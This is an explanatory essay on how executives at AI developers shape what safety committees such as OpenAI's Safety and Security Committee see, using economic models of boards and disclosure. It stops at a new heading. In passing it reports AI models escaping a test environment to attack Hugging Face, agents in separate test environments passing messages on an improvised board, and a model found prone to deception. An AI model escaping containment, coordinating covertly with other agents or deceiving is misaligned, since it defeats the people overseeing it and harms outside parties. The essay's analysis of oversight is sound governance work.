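# Management control of information, timing and agenda before AI safety committees

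## How a safety committee depends on the executives it oversees

A safety committee is a body inside or above an AI developer that can delay or block the training or release of a model. It is meant to ensure that the executives responsible for revenue and launch dates are not the only people deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. In practice, the committee rarely tests a model itself. It meets occasionally, reads papers by the company's staff, listens to a presentation and then decides. Most of what it knows about the model therefore comes from the executives whose plan it may have to reject.

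Boards of ordinary companies depend on management in much the same way, and lawyers and economists have studied the problem there for decades. At AI developers, the tests also change from one model to the next, so a director who learned to read last year's results can't count on that knowledge this year.

### Board committees, review panels and advisory groups

A board committee consists of directors, usually from outside the company, and takes its power from the board, which can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. An internal review panel consists of employees, often senior ones, who can hold up a release, but under rules that management wrote and can usually rewrite. An advisory group reads the same evidence and makes a recommendation, but somebody else decides. Strictly speaking, an advisory group is not a safety committee, though it shapes what the committee sees. One way to tell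 these bodies apart is to ask what happens when the body objects and the chief executive wants to go ahead anyway.

A safety committee's name is a poor guide to its independence from management. When OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). By September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it was to become an independent board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was no longer listed as a member, and the committee could now delay a release. The earlier Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was, despite its name, an internal panel through which OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reviewed releases in the GPT-4 period.

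### Who can stop a release

OpenAI has the fullest public record. Its internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the test reports on each release in scope and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for catastrophic risks, the chief executive or a designated deputy makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any risk that remains after safeguards. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The SAG can't stop a release, because leadership can decide without it and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

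The strongest powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appear in a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI in October 2025. The company was then reorganising its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit controls the corporation, and the SSC is part of the nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the SSC has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, which the nonprofit and the corporation agreed to write into a contract. It can also demand mitigations, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. In these decisions, its members may consider only the mission and not the financial interests of stockholders.

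Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the approval right reaches. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, says the company has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial, which the group also quotes. He said that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay, and that on many other occasions its requests for more data had ended up delaying a model.

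OpenAI's published rules do not yet reflect these arrangements. The *Preparedness Framework* predates the reorganisation and describes a weaker committee, which has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from leadership, while the full board may reverse a decision. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, still referred readers to the older document for details of who decides on deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way, so the roles may soon change. In that breach, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

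OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached "Critical", its highest danger threshold. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at that level for cybersecurity. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not yet updated the framework with safeguards for such a model. An SSC member who reviewed Astra at that point would have had no published standard for judging the safeguards, and would have depended on the executives for both the standard and the measurements.

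The 2025 editions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, which both companies revise often, keep decisions about releasing a model inside the company. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether training and deployment may go ahead. Before going ahead, they share their decision and the underlying report with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to elect directors. The policy gives neither the board nor the Trust a vote on the release. The board could still use its ordinary power over the chief executive, but it would have to act on its own initiative and against a decision the executives had already made.

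Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" finds its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The bodies that could make this decision include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. On paper, these internal panels can block a release, but Google DeepMind says that co-founder Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council and chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council.

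| Body | Kind | Can it stop a release? | Who briefs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: SSC | Committee of the nonprofit's board | Yes | Company leadership, plus regular contact with safety and security teams |
| OpenAI: SAG | Advisory group | No | Staff who test the model and its safeguards |
| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Executives | Yes | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports |
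| Anthropic: board and Long-Term Benefit Trust (2025 policy) | Board and outside trust | No vote under the policy; the board keeps its general powers | The two executives who made the decision |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils (2025 framework) | Internal review panels | Yes, for models at a critical capability level | Staff who write the safety case |

The SSC has the best information rights of any outside body in the table. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, its chair may attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees. The chair also receives the information the board regularly gets and any further safety information that reaches the board. But this clause does not entitle the chair to hear about a problem that executives have not told the board about. Another clause, on the nonprofit's access to the corporation's employees, might fill that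 gap, and under it the nonprofit's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs.

### One release, from the test results to the vote

Take an invented release at a company with OpenAI's arrangements. Engineers run automated tests on a nearly finished model, and it succeeds in nine of thirty simulated break-ins. The company had fixed twelve in advance as the sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. An engineer then gives the model better tools and repeats the test, and it succeeds in fourteen. (Retests of this kind do move results. In its governance framework OpenAI treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, for this reason.)

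Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The SAG reads both, perhaps asks for deeper tests or an outside opinion, and sends leadership a recommendation. The chief executive decides in favour of the release. Leadership then briefs the SSC, whose members ask questions and approve the release, delay it or ask for more. Somewhere along this route executives have made four choices:

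1. Whether to submit the release at all. Under the 2024 arrangements, leadership briefs the SSC on "major model releases", and somebody has to judge whether this model is a major release or an update to an old one. The written condition that settles such questions is the review trigger.
2. What to include. The evidence package, meaning the test results, risk assessments and summaries that the committee gets for this decision, could contain the nine, the fourteen or both.
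3. When to send it. The members may have two weeks with the package or one evening.
4. What to ask. "Do you approve the launch on Tuesday?" is a different question from "Should we launch, launch to a few customers, or wait a month?" Whoever picks the wording is the agenda setter, and the rules on who holds that role differ from company to company.

None of this need be dishonest. Somebody has to make these choices, and often only the executives know enough to make them.

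These choices about what information goes to whom may soon come up more often, and earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate controls for research, for use by the company's own staff and for public release. Someone has to make these choices again at each step from one stage to the next.

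It also matters who puts the package together. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, but does not dispute that separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. If so, the SAG and one executive may be the first to see the different risks together, and a committee member who wants an overview of all the risks has few other people to ask.

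### Why part-time directors know less

Information asymmetry is the gap between what executives know about the company and what the people overseeing them know. Some gap is unavoidable, because executives work on the company every day. It is wider for outside directors, who have other jobs. When the SSC took its present form in 2024, Kolter was running a university department and another member, Adam D'Angelo, the question-and-answer site Quora. A committee can narrow the gap with its own staff, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has anyone dedicated to overseeing the corporation.

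Expertise closes part of the gap. Paul Christiano is a well-known researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) announced in September that he was joining both the nonprofit's board and the SSC, and offered the committee "expertise and assistance". A member with that background can look at the break-in test and see that the tools were poor, but even an expert won't know about a retest that nobody mentioned.

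The SAG has roughly the reverse problem. Its members are close to the evidence and can probably find the engineer who ran the retest, but they owe their seats to the leadership they advise.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, is the standard description of this situation. It distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

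In their model, a principal (here, the committee) has the right to choose among several projects that look alike from outside, at least one of which would be a disaster, and an agent (here, the executives) can recommend one. The principal learns what the projects are like with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Either can raise that probability by working harder. If the principal learns, the principal chooses. If only the agent learns, the agent recommends a favourite and the principal, who would otherwise be guessing, accepts it. If neither learns anything, they leave things as they are. The agent therefore controls the outcome in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, despite having no formal authority. If the committee informs itself one time in five and the executives are informed nine times in ten, the executives effectively decide 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time.

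The model also explains why a committee might let this happen. Let B be the value to the committee of its preferred project, and α the probability that the executives' favourite is the same one. Before the cost of finding things out, the committee can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B.

Moving from complete ignorance (E = 0) to full knowledge (E = 1) is worth (1 − αe) × B. With e at 0.9, that is only 0.19B if management is highly trusted (α = 0.9), but 0.55B if α is 0.5. A committee that trusts its executives therefore has little reason to check on them, and then can't easily notice if the trust is misplaced. Checking also has a drawback, because in the model an agent whom the principal often overrules puts less effort into finding things out.

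One assumption fits AI releases badly, namely that the principal neither gains nor loses when the agent's preferred project is wrong for it. A dangerous model could leave everyone worse off than no release would. Suppose the committee loses L if it accepts a bad recommendation. An uninformed committee should then agree only if α × B is greater than (1 − α) × L. At α = 0.9, the possible loss must be less than nine times the benefit. The loss may well be larger than that for the catastrophic risks these committees exist to prevent, and then an uninformed committee should refuse. Refusal is the only power it can use without knowing much. It can also ask for more data and wait, which turns some formal authority into real authority. Kolter's testimony suggests that the SSC does this more often than it formally requests a delay.

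It is still unclear how much real authority the SSC has. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its powers. This could be because executives respect the committee, or equally because it objects only when they have little reason to resist. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, relays Jain's explanation that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier ones. Jackson treats the decision as the company's own. But the SSC may have refused the release, or management may have found the problem and told the committee afterwards, so the case doesn't show which of them is in control.

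### Four causes of a badly informed committee

The invented model from earlier had nine break-ins on the first test and fourteen on the second. If the committee votes believing that the number is nine, it could have come to believe this in any of four ways.

An executive may have told the members that the model never did better than nine, which is false. Or whoever wrote the briefing may have reported the nine accurately and deliberately left out the fourteen, expecting trouble. Every sentence in such a briefing can be true. It may also be that nobody hid anything, but the company has never sent retests to the committee and no one thought to start. (Whole launches can go unreported too, as when OpenAI's board got no advance word of ChatGPT.) Finally, the fourteen may have been on page 212 of a package that arrived the night before, and the members missed it because they had too much material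 to read.

The later sections treat these causes separately because each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Checking the briefing against the raw results exposes false statements, and penalties may deter future ones, but neither will change a habit that no one thinks is wrong. A written duty to report works better against habits. Omissions can be addressed with a list of what every package must contain, or with a source outside management. Requiring management to send everything would reveal what had been omitted, but it would also give the committee too much to read.

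Outsiders often cannot tell why a committee was not told about a problem. Not For Private Gain recounts that, in the months before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI team noticed AI agents in separate test environments exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not grasp what it meant. On June 27 the staff handling the problem linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. The public does not know whether the SSC heard about the earlier events. If it did not, the staff who saw the message board may not have recognised anything worth reporting, but that would not explain silence after June 27.

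Fear can also keep people silent without anyone ordering it. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the SSC and the SAG. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the firings, and what the company had said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side's account of the dispute, but if it is right, the SSC could lose information that no executive decided to withhold.

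## Why executives may withhold information from a body that can refuse them

An executive who reports a bad test result to a safety committee gives it a reason to refuse the release. Yet executives tell their boards much that no rule requires them to disclose, presumably because they get something in return. Economists who model boards usually assume they get advice. These models concern investments and takeovers, and some of their conclusions fail for a body whose main power is to refuse. But the models give fairly exact conditions under which an executive will share information, withhold it, or arrange not to learn it.

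### Advice in exchange for scrutiny

The best-known model comes from *A Theory of Friendly Boards* by the economists Adams and Ferreira (2005), which the Journal of Finance published in 2007. In the model, the board advises the chief executive and also monitors, which here means taking over the choice of project. A board that knows more about the company does both jobs better.

Events run in this order:

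1. Shareholders elect a board and decide how independent it will be. Confronting the chief executive costs an independent board less.
2. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the board finds out anyway.
3. The board researches one set of projects, which is all it has time for, and decides how hard to monitor. If it doesn't know which set matters, its research is useless.
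4. If monitoring succeeds, the board picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks, after hearing the board's advice.

The chief executive wants a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders, and also values being in control for its own sake. Let A be the value to the chief executive of better advice, K the value of staying in control, and p the amount by which disclosure raises the chance that the board takes over. There is one consolation, M: if the board does take over, the chief executive would rather it knew what it was doing. Disclosure then pays if

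A + p × M ≥ p × K.

Invented values of A = 10, M = 2 and K = 32 illustrate the trade-off. If disclosure to a friendly board raises the chance of a takeover by 20 percentage points, the chief executive gains 10.4 and loses 6.4, and so shares the information. If an independent board would use the same information more aggressively, raising the chance by 50 points, the chief executive gains 11 and loses 16, and so withholds it. The gain equals the loss when the increase is about 33 points. In the model, this increase, p, rises in proportion to the board's independence, so there can be a level of independence above which the chief executive withholds information.

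If the chief executive tells an independent board nothing, the board may still take over the decision, but it must then decide without the chief executive's information. Shareholders therefore have to weigh a board's independence against how much it will be told. Adams and Ferreira find that a fully independent board is best when the chief executive cares little about control and will share information anyway. It can also be best when the chief executive cares so much about control that only a very friendly board would learn anything. Between these extremes, shareholders do better with a friendlier board.

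This conclusion depends on how often the chief executive is the only person with the information. Above a certain frequency, shareholders should never accept the chief executive's silence, because the board "can do nothing but rely on the CEO's information". The argument for a friendly committee is therefore strongest where the committee has no other source of information, which is close to the position of many safety committees. A committee can weaken the argument by finding other sources. Adams and Ferreira warn that making boards more independent won't improve governance unless they also get better access to information.

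### What directors report

Adams later tested part of the theory by surveying directors for *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (2009). In 2006 she wrote to all 1,372 resident non-executive directors of listed Swedish companies, and 502 (36.6%) replied. They rated statements, some about a recent strategic decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

Directors mostly felt well informed, and on average they rated the statement that management had given them sufficient information at 4.8. They also saw themselves more as advisers than as monitors. They rated "The CEO often asks me to provide advice and counsel" at about 4.0, and the statement that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy at 2.5.

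Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt significantly better informed, as the theory predicts. Directors who mainly monitored felt slightly worse informed, which the theory also predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did say less in board discussions, and they were less likely to think that management valued their contribution.

This evidence is hard to weigh. A chief executive may ask for advice from the directors who already know most, in which case the advice didn't cause the candour. A director's feeling of being well informed is also poor evidence about withholding. In the invented release described earlier, a director who had never heard of the retest that raised nine break-ins to fourteen would still give management a 5 or a 6. Adams also surveyed chief executives, but she did not ask whether they gave the board enough information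 because she doubted that they would admit it if they hadn't.

*The Effect of Friendly Boards on Asset Prices* (2025) reports that companies with friendly boards run a higher risk of a sudden crash in their share price, and suggests groupthink as the reason. This is a correlation, and share prices are very different from model safety. Still, if friendly boards heard bad news earlier, one might expect a lower crash risk.

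### When silence gives an executive away

A committee might hope to overcome withholding by assuming that undisclosed information is unfavourable, since executives would have shared good news. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) made this argument about a salesman whose customers assume that anything he leaves out is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year.

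Suppose a retest could show 0, 10, 20 or 30 break-ins in thirty attempts, all equally likely. The executive can withhold the result but not falsify it, and wants the committee to believe the number is low. If the committee hears nothing and assumes the average, 15, an executive with a result of 0 or 10 will disclose it. Silence must then mean 20 or 30, an average of 25, so an executive with a 20 will disclose it too. Only an executive with a 30 would stay silent, so the committee can infer the result and the executive gains nothing by withholding it.

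The reasoning needs the committee to know that the retest took place. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye showed what happens if it doesn't. Keep the same four results, but let there be only a 50% chance that anyone ran the retest at all. Silence can now be innocent. Suppose executives keep back a 20 or a 30. A committee that hears nothing should then expect

(0.5 × 15 + 0.125 × 20 + 0.125 × 30) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 18.3 break-ins.

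An executive with a score of 10 will still disclose it, but one with a 20 looks better by staying quiet, and one with a 30 looks much better. The committee correctly estimates the average score among executives who stay quiet, but it can't tell those with nothing to report from those hiding a 30.

Executives disclose more as the committee becomes more confident that the retest took place. Once the committee puts the chance at two in three or higher, an executive with a result of 20 does better to disclose it. An executive with a 30, the result a safety committee most needs, still withholds it as long as the committee has any doubt, because silence could then mean that there was no retest.

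Adams and Ferreira explain why a board can't simply punish a chief executive for saying nothing. Directors spend little time at the company and may not know what to ask for. If chief executives often have no information to share, a penalty for silence would mostly punish executives who had withheld nothing.

The committee therefore needs to know which tests exist, even before it sees any results. In medicine, major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, so a missing result is visible. A safety committee with a similar list of tests could return to Milgrom's reasoning and treat every missing result as bad news.

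### Truthful results from a convenient test

Executives who must report everything they find can still choose what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) studies how much someone can gain from that choice alone. In its example, a prosecutor must report the full outcome of an investigation but decides what to investigate. The judge knows this, and knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor can still obtain convictions in 60% of cases.

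Suppose executives and the committee agree that a new model has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and the committee will approve its release only if that chance is 20% or less. Without a test, the committee refuses. The executives want approval whether or not the model is safe, but they must report every test result honestly.

If executives choose a test that every safe model passes and every unsafe one fails, the committee approves 60% of the time.

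Now let them choose a more lenient test, which passes every safe model and also a share x of the unsafe ones. Out of all models, 60% are safe and pass, and 40% × x are unsafe and pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is

0.4x ÷ (0.6 + 0.4x).

The executives want x, the share of unsafe models that pass the test, to be as large as possible without pushing the probability that a passing model is unsafe above 20%. Setting that probability, 0.4x / (0.6 + 0.4x), equal to 0.2 gives 0.4x = 0.12 + 0.08x, so 0.32x = 0.12 and x = 0.375. The test should therefore pass 37.5% of unsafe models. The committee then approves in 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 75% of cases.

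No test can raise the probability of approval above 75%. Averaged over all possible results, the committee's estimate must equal the 40% it started with. If it approves with probability P, its estimate is at most 20% in those cases and at most 100% in the others. So 0.2P + (1 − P) must be at least 0.4, and P is at most 0.75. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that choosing the test this way is worth at least as much to the sender as any other form of communication, so concealment or clever wording couldn't raise the figure above 75% if the committee reasons correctly.

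The lenient test leaves the committee no better off than if it had refused every model. Suppose the committee counts a safe release as a gain of 1 and an unsafe one as a loss of 4, so that it breaks even at a 20% chance that a release is unsafe (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). Over a hundred models, the committee gains 60 with the perfect test. With the lenient test, it gains the same 60 from the safe models but loses 15 × 4 = 60 on the unsafe ones, for a net gain of zero.

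Real executives can rarely tune a test so finely, but they (or the staff who report to them) decide how long testers get, what tools the model has and which dangers to test for. How much executives gain from a lenient test also depends on what they believe. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) extends the analysis to people who start from different beliefs. If the executives think the model has only a 10% chance of being unsafe, they expect the perfect test to produce approval 90% of the time and the lenient one about 94%. Executives who are confident that the model is safe therefore have less to gain from a weak test, but also less reason to pay for a strong one.

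### A stricter standard brings better evidence

The committee can defend itself by setting a stricter standard than it needs. Suppose it announces that it will approve a model only if the chance that the model is unsafe is 5% or less, although its real break-even point is still 20%. The same calculation gives x ≈ 0.079, so the executives must choose a test that catches about 92% of unsafe models.

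| Outcome for every 100 models | Approved | Unsafe among those approved | Net gain to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Lenient test, 20% standard | 75 | 15 | 0 |
| Test that meets a 5% standard | about 63 | about 3 | about 47 |

If a result leaves the chance at 15%, approving is better than refusing by the committee's own values, and executives who expect it to give in will supply the weaker test. The announcement works only if the members will stick to it or really are more cautious than the people they represent.

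*Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2024) models a chief executive who is too keen on expansion and needs the company board's approval. Everyone can see what a routine project is worth, but the chief executive can influence what the company learns about a novel one, which involves a new technology or market. A board that can commit to its approval standards in advance should set a higher one for novel projects. Otherwise, very cautious directors can serve the same purpose, though they will also reject some good routine projects.

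In this model, the best board is either neutral or very cautious. The chief executive wants too many projects but not all of them, so the average project she likes may be good enough for a slightly cautious board. She can then carry on as before with novel projects, while the board still turns down some good routine ones. The best board is more likely to be very cautious if the chief executive is badly biased or most projects are novel.

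Frontier AI models look more like the novel projects, which would favour a strict standard, preferably a written one. (OpenAI had not yet published one for Astra's safeguards.) But if a committee mostly receives minor updates, very cautious members could block many harmless ones.

Being able to check the executives' evidence also gets the committee better information, even if it never runs a check. Suppose it can commission a perfect check for 0.2, a fifth of what it gains from a safe release. After a pass, the check is worth commissioning if the expected loss from release, 4 times the chance that the model is unsafe, exceeds 0.2. This happens when that chance is above 5%. Executives who want to avoid the check will therefore choose a test that lowers the chance to 5%, as they would if the committee had announced the stricter standard. If the check costs 0.8 or more, the committee gains nothing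 by commissioning it after a pass on the lenient test, so executives can go back to that test.

*How CEO-Friendly Should Boards With Limited Attention Be?* (Gregor and Michaeli, 2021) models busy directors, for whom learning more takes effort. The chief executive gives them a report just precise enough that they look no further, and a less friendly board gets a more informative report. Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* predicts the opposite, but it assumes that the chief executive already has the information and decides whether to share it. In Gregor and Michaeli's model, the chief executive decides how much to find out, knowing that the board will see it.

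Both situations arise before a release. An executive who has seen the fourteen break-ins is in the situation Adams and Ferreira describe, and one deciding whether to pay for a retest is in the one Gregor and Michaeli describe. A tough committee may therefore get better tests but hear less about anything found outside them.

### Friendly and antagonistic boards

Whether a tough board helps on balance may depend on how much the executives themselves know. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) models a chief executive who wants to invest more than shareholders do and has a signal about the right amount that may be wrong. The board can ask the chief executive or put effort into investigating for itself. A friendly board shares some of the chief executive's enthusiasm and gets honest answers more easily. An antagonistic board, which wants to invest less than shareholders do, expects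 to disagree with the chief executive, so it works harder to find out the truth.

If the chief executive's information is precise and the board can't bind itself to a decision rule, they find that a friendly board is usually better. If the information is noisy, there is little to learn by asking, and an antagonistic board is better. It is also better if the board can commit itself in advance to what it will do with each answer, because it then needs less goodwill to get a truthful one. (At the extremes the board should simply be neutral. A chief executive with almost no bias will tell it the truth anyway, and one with a very large bias won't tell it anything useful.)

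The chief executive of an AI developer knows far more than the committee about customers, costs and launch plans. The advantage may be smaller when it comes to what a model can do, since nobody in the company knew about the fourteen break-ins until an engineer tried better tools. For questions about a model's capabilities, *Biased Boards* suggests choosing members who will investigate for themselves. The case for members whom executives trust is stronger when the danger is already clear to staff and the question is whether the committee will hear of it.

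Antagonism can go too far. In a later summary of the work, Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2024) give the OpenAI board's short-lived removal of its chief executive as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship. The example illustrates the term but doesn't test the theory, which doesn't cover what happens to a board after it dismisses someone and has to reverse the decision.

Executives may also respond by making the subject harder to understand. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) considers a chief executive who can choose complex projects because they widen the information gap between the executive and the board. Executives decide how to package an AI release, and although few would design one just to confuse a committee, a launch that combines a new model, new tools and a new kind of customer is harder to review than three separate launches.

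### How a safety veto differs

The argument for friendliness depends on A, the value of the committee's advice. Executives may well want advice on strategy from experienced directors, but it is less clear that they want it from a body that exists to refuse releases. If A is zero, the condition for disclosure becomes p × M ≥ p × K, so p cancels out and the executive discloses only if M is at least as large as K. A committee with no useful advice to offer therefore can't get executives to be more candid by being friendlier, unless it gives up its power altogether.

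Some safety committees can offer advice. The SSC includes Christiano, and a company struggling to make a model safe might welcome the help. The friendly-board argument therefore has some force for an expert committee that hears about problems early enough to help, but much less for one that first sees the evidence a few days before launch.

The condition also suggests which dangers executives will be open about. M is large when an executive fears the mistakes an uninformed committee might make, and K is large when the launch matters a great deal. Executives who are frightened by a result have good reason to share it. Executives are most likely to keep quiet about dangers they think other people exaggerate, and a second opinion would be most useful on those dangers.

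A safety committee with a veto has an advantage over the boards in these models because it can respond to silence by refusing, which hurts the executives. A board that takes over an investment has to choose something, and without information it chooses badly. Suppose the committee refuses whenever it expects more than twelve break-ins. In Dye's example, it expects 18.3 when executives say nothing, so it refuses, and an executive gains nothing by hiding a figure of 20.

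The threat of refusal works against executives who submit nothing, but less well against those who submit selectively. If the package contains a genuine result of nine, the committee may be ready to approve, and executives then gain by not mentioning the fourteen. The threat is also weaker when refusal leads to something the committee likes even less than approval, because executives will know that it is reluctant to refuse. Economists study this problem with models of agenda setting.

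Two simplifications probably make these models too pessimistic. First, they cover a single decision, whereas a safety committee will see the same executives again at the next release, and an executive who hid a bad result has to hope that it never comes out. Second, they assume that one person has all the information. At an AI developer, dozens of people may know about a retest, and any of them might mention it unless they are afraid to.

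The investment models also assume that a bad project only costs shareholders money. In these models, a friendly board accepts a few more bad projects in return for better information about all projects. That trade can be sensible if the losses are moderate and gains elsewhere make up for them. It is much harder to defend if one bad approval could do very large and irreversible harm to people outside the company.

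### Compulsory access and separate advisers

One reply to the friendly-board argument is to require executives to hand over information, so that the committee can be independent without relying on their goodwill. Adams and Ferreira accept a version of this reply. They expected the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives certify their companies' financial statements, to narrow the information gap and so make friendly boards less important. The SSC's information rights under the California memorandum have a similar purpose.

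A right to information is weakest in the situation Dye describes, where the committee does not know whether executives have relevant information. The committee can demand the results of a retest it has heard of. For other retests, it depends on somebody recognising that the duty to report applies, and it cannot easily tell a company that broke this duty from one that had nothing to report.

Executives who must hand over everything may choose to learn less. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a trial, the prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report whatever the investigation finds. They justify this assumption by citing the American rule that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The prosecutor still wins convictions in 60% of cases, although only 30% of defendants are guilty. A compulsory-access rule for a safety committee would therefore have to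 give it some say in which tests the company runs and when, as well as a right to the results.

The other solution is to have different people advise and monitor. Several European countries have two-tier boards, in which a management board runs the company and a supervisory board oversees it. In Adams and Ferreira's version, the management board only advises and the supervisory board only monitors. The chief executive can be frank with the management board because it has no power to interfere. The supervisory board should be fully independent, since it would gain nothing by being friendly to the chief executive.

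The advisers get all the information, but when the chief executive's M is smaller than K, the supervisory board gets nothing from management and must rely on what it finds out for itself. If the chief executive is the only informed person nine times in ten, the supervisory board monitors on average at a tenth of the strength it would have with full information. Adams and Ferreira still prefer separate advisory and supervisory boards when the chief executive cares a great deal about control, because a single board would then have to be so friendly that it monitored even less.

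The separation also depends on the advisers keeping what they hear confidential. If they told the supervisory board everything, the chief executive would treat both bodies as one and no longer have a reason to talk freely. OpenAI's structure raises the same difficulty. If everything its Safety Advisory Group reads goes to the SSC, executives may become more careful about what they let the group see, but if some of it doesn't, the SSC may learn of problems after everyone else.

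For a safety committee, the second risk seems worse, because OpenAI's advisers can't stop a release and the body that can would be deciding without the evidence. The comparison isn't exact, since the advisory group gets much of its evidence from the staff who run the tests, and executives would have to interfere with those staff to withhold it. Even so, separating the power to advise from the power to refuse makes sense only if the body that can refuse has its own source of information, such as internal audit or outside assessors.

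## Checking that every launch reaches the committee

In the economists' models, a board may lack the facts, but it knows there is a decision to make. A safety committee may not know even that. In 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling its outside directors, and Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had reviewed it. OpenAI's former chief technology officer says that Altman wrongly told her a new model didn't need the DSB's review.

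Much of the evidence comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which Musk lost (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Several former insiders testified under oath, though some had reasons to dislike Altman or to help Musk.

### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Three people who were then outside directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI have since said that the board had no warning.

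Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member and an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, said in a May 2024 podcast, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). She was not under oath, and she had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment, and Altman has disputed her recollection of events.

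Toner repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition, which the jury watched on May 6, 2026. According to the trial blog by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, she said she had found out from screenshots on Twitter. This hadn't surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company.

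Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in person the same day and remembered a stronger reaction. She said that the entire board voiced "extreme concern" about such a launch happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and her colleagues observed that Zilis's answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition.

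Tasha McCauley, who like Toner had voted to remove Altman, testified the next day that directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the ChatGPT launch among the things Altman had not told the board about.

None of the three is a neutral witness, but they agree with each other, Toner had said the same thing two years before the trial, and a single email notifying the directors would prove them wrong. The outside directors very likely had no notice.

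Some directors did know, however, since Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, both sat on the board. If executives are directors, a rule that management must "inform the board" is too loose, because somebody could argue that the board already knew. The rule should name an outside director who must receive the notice.

### Microsoft's test in India

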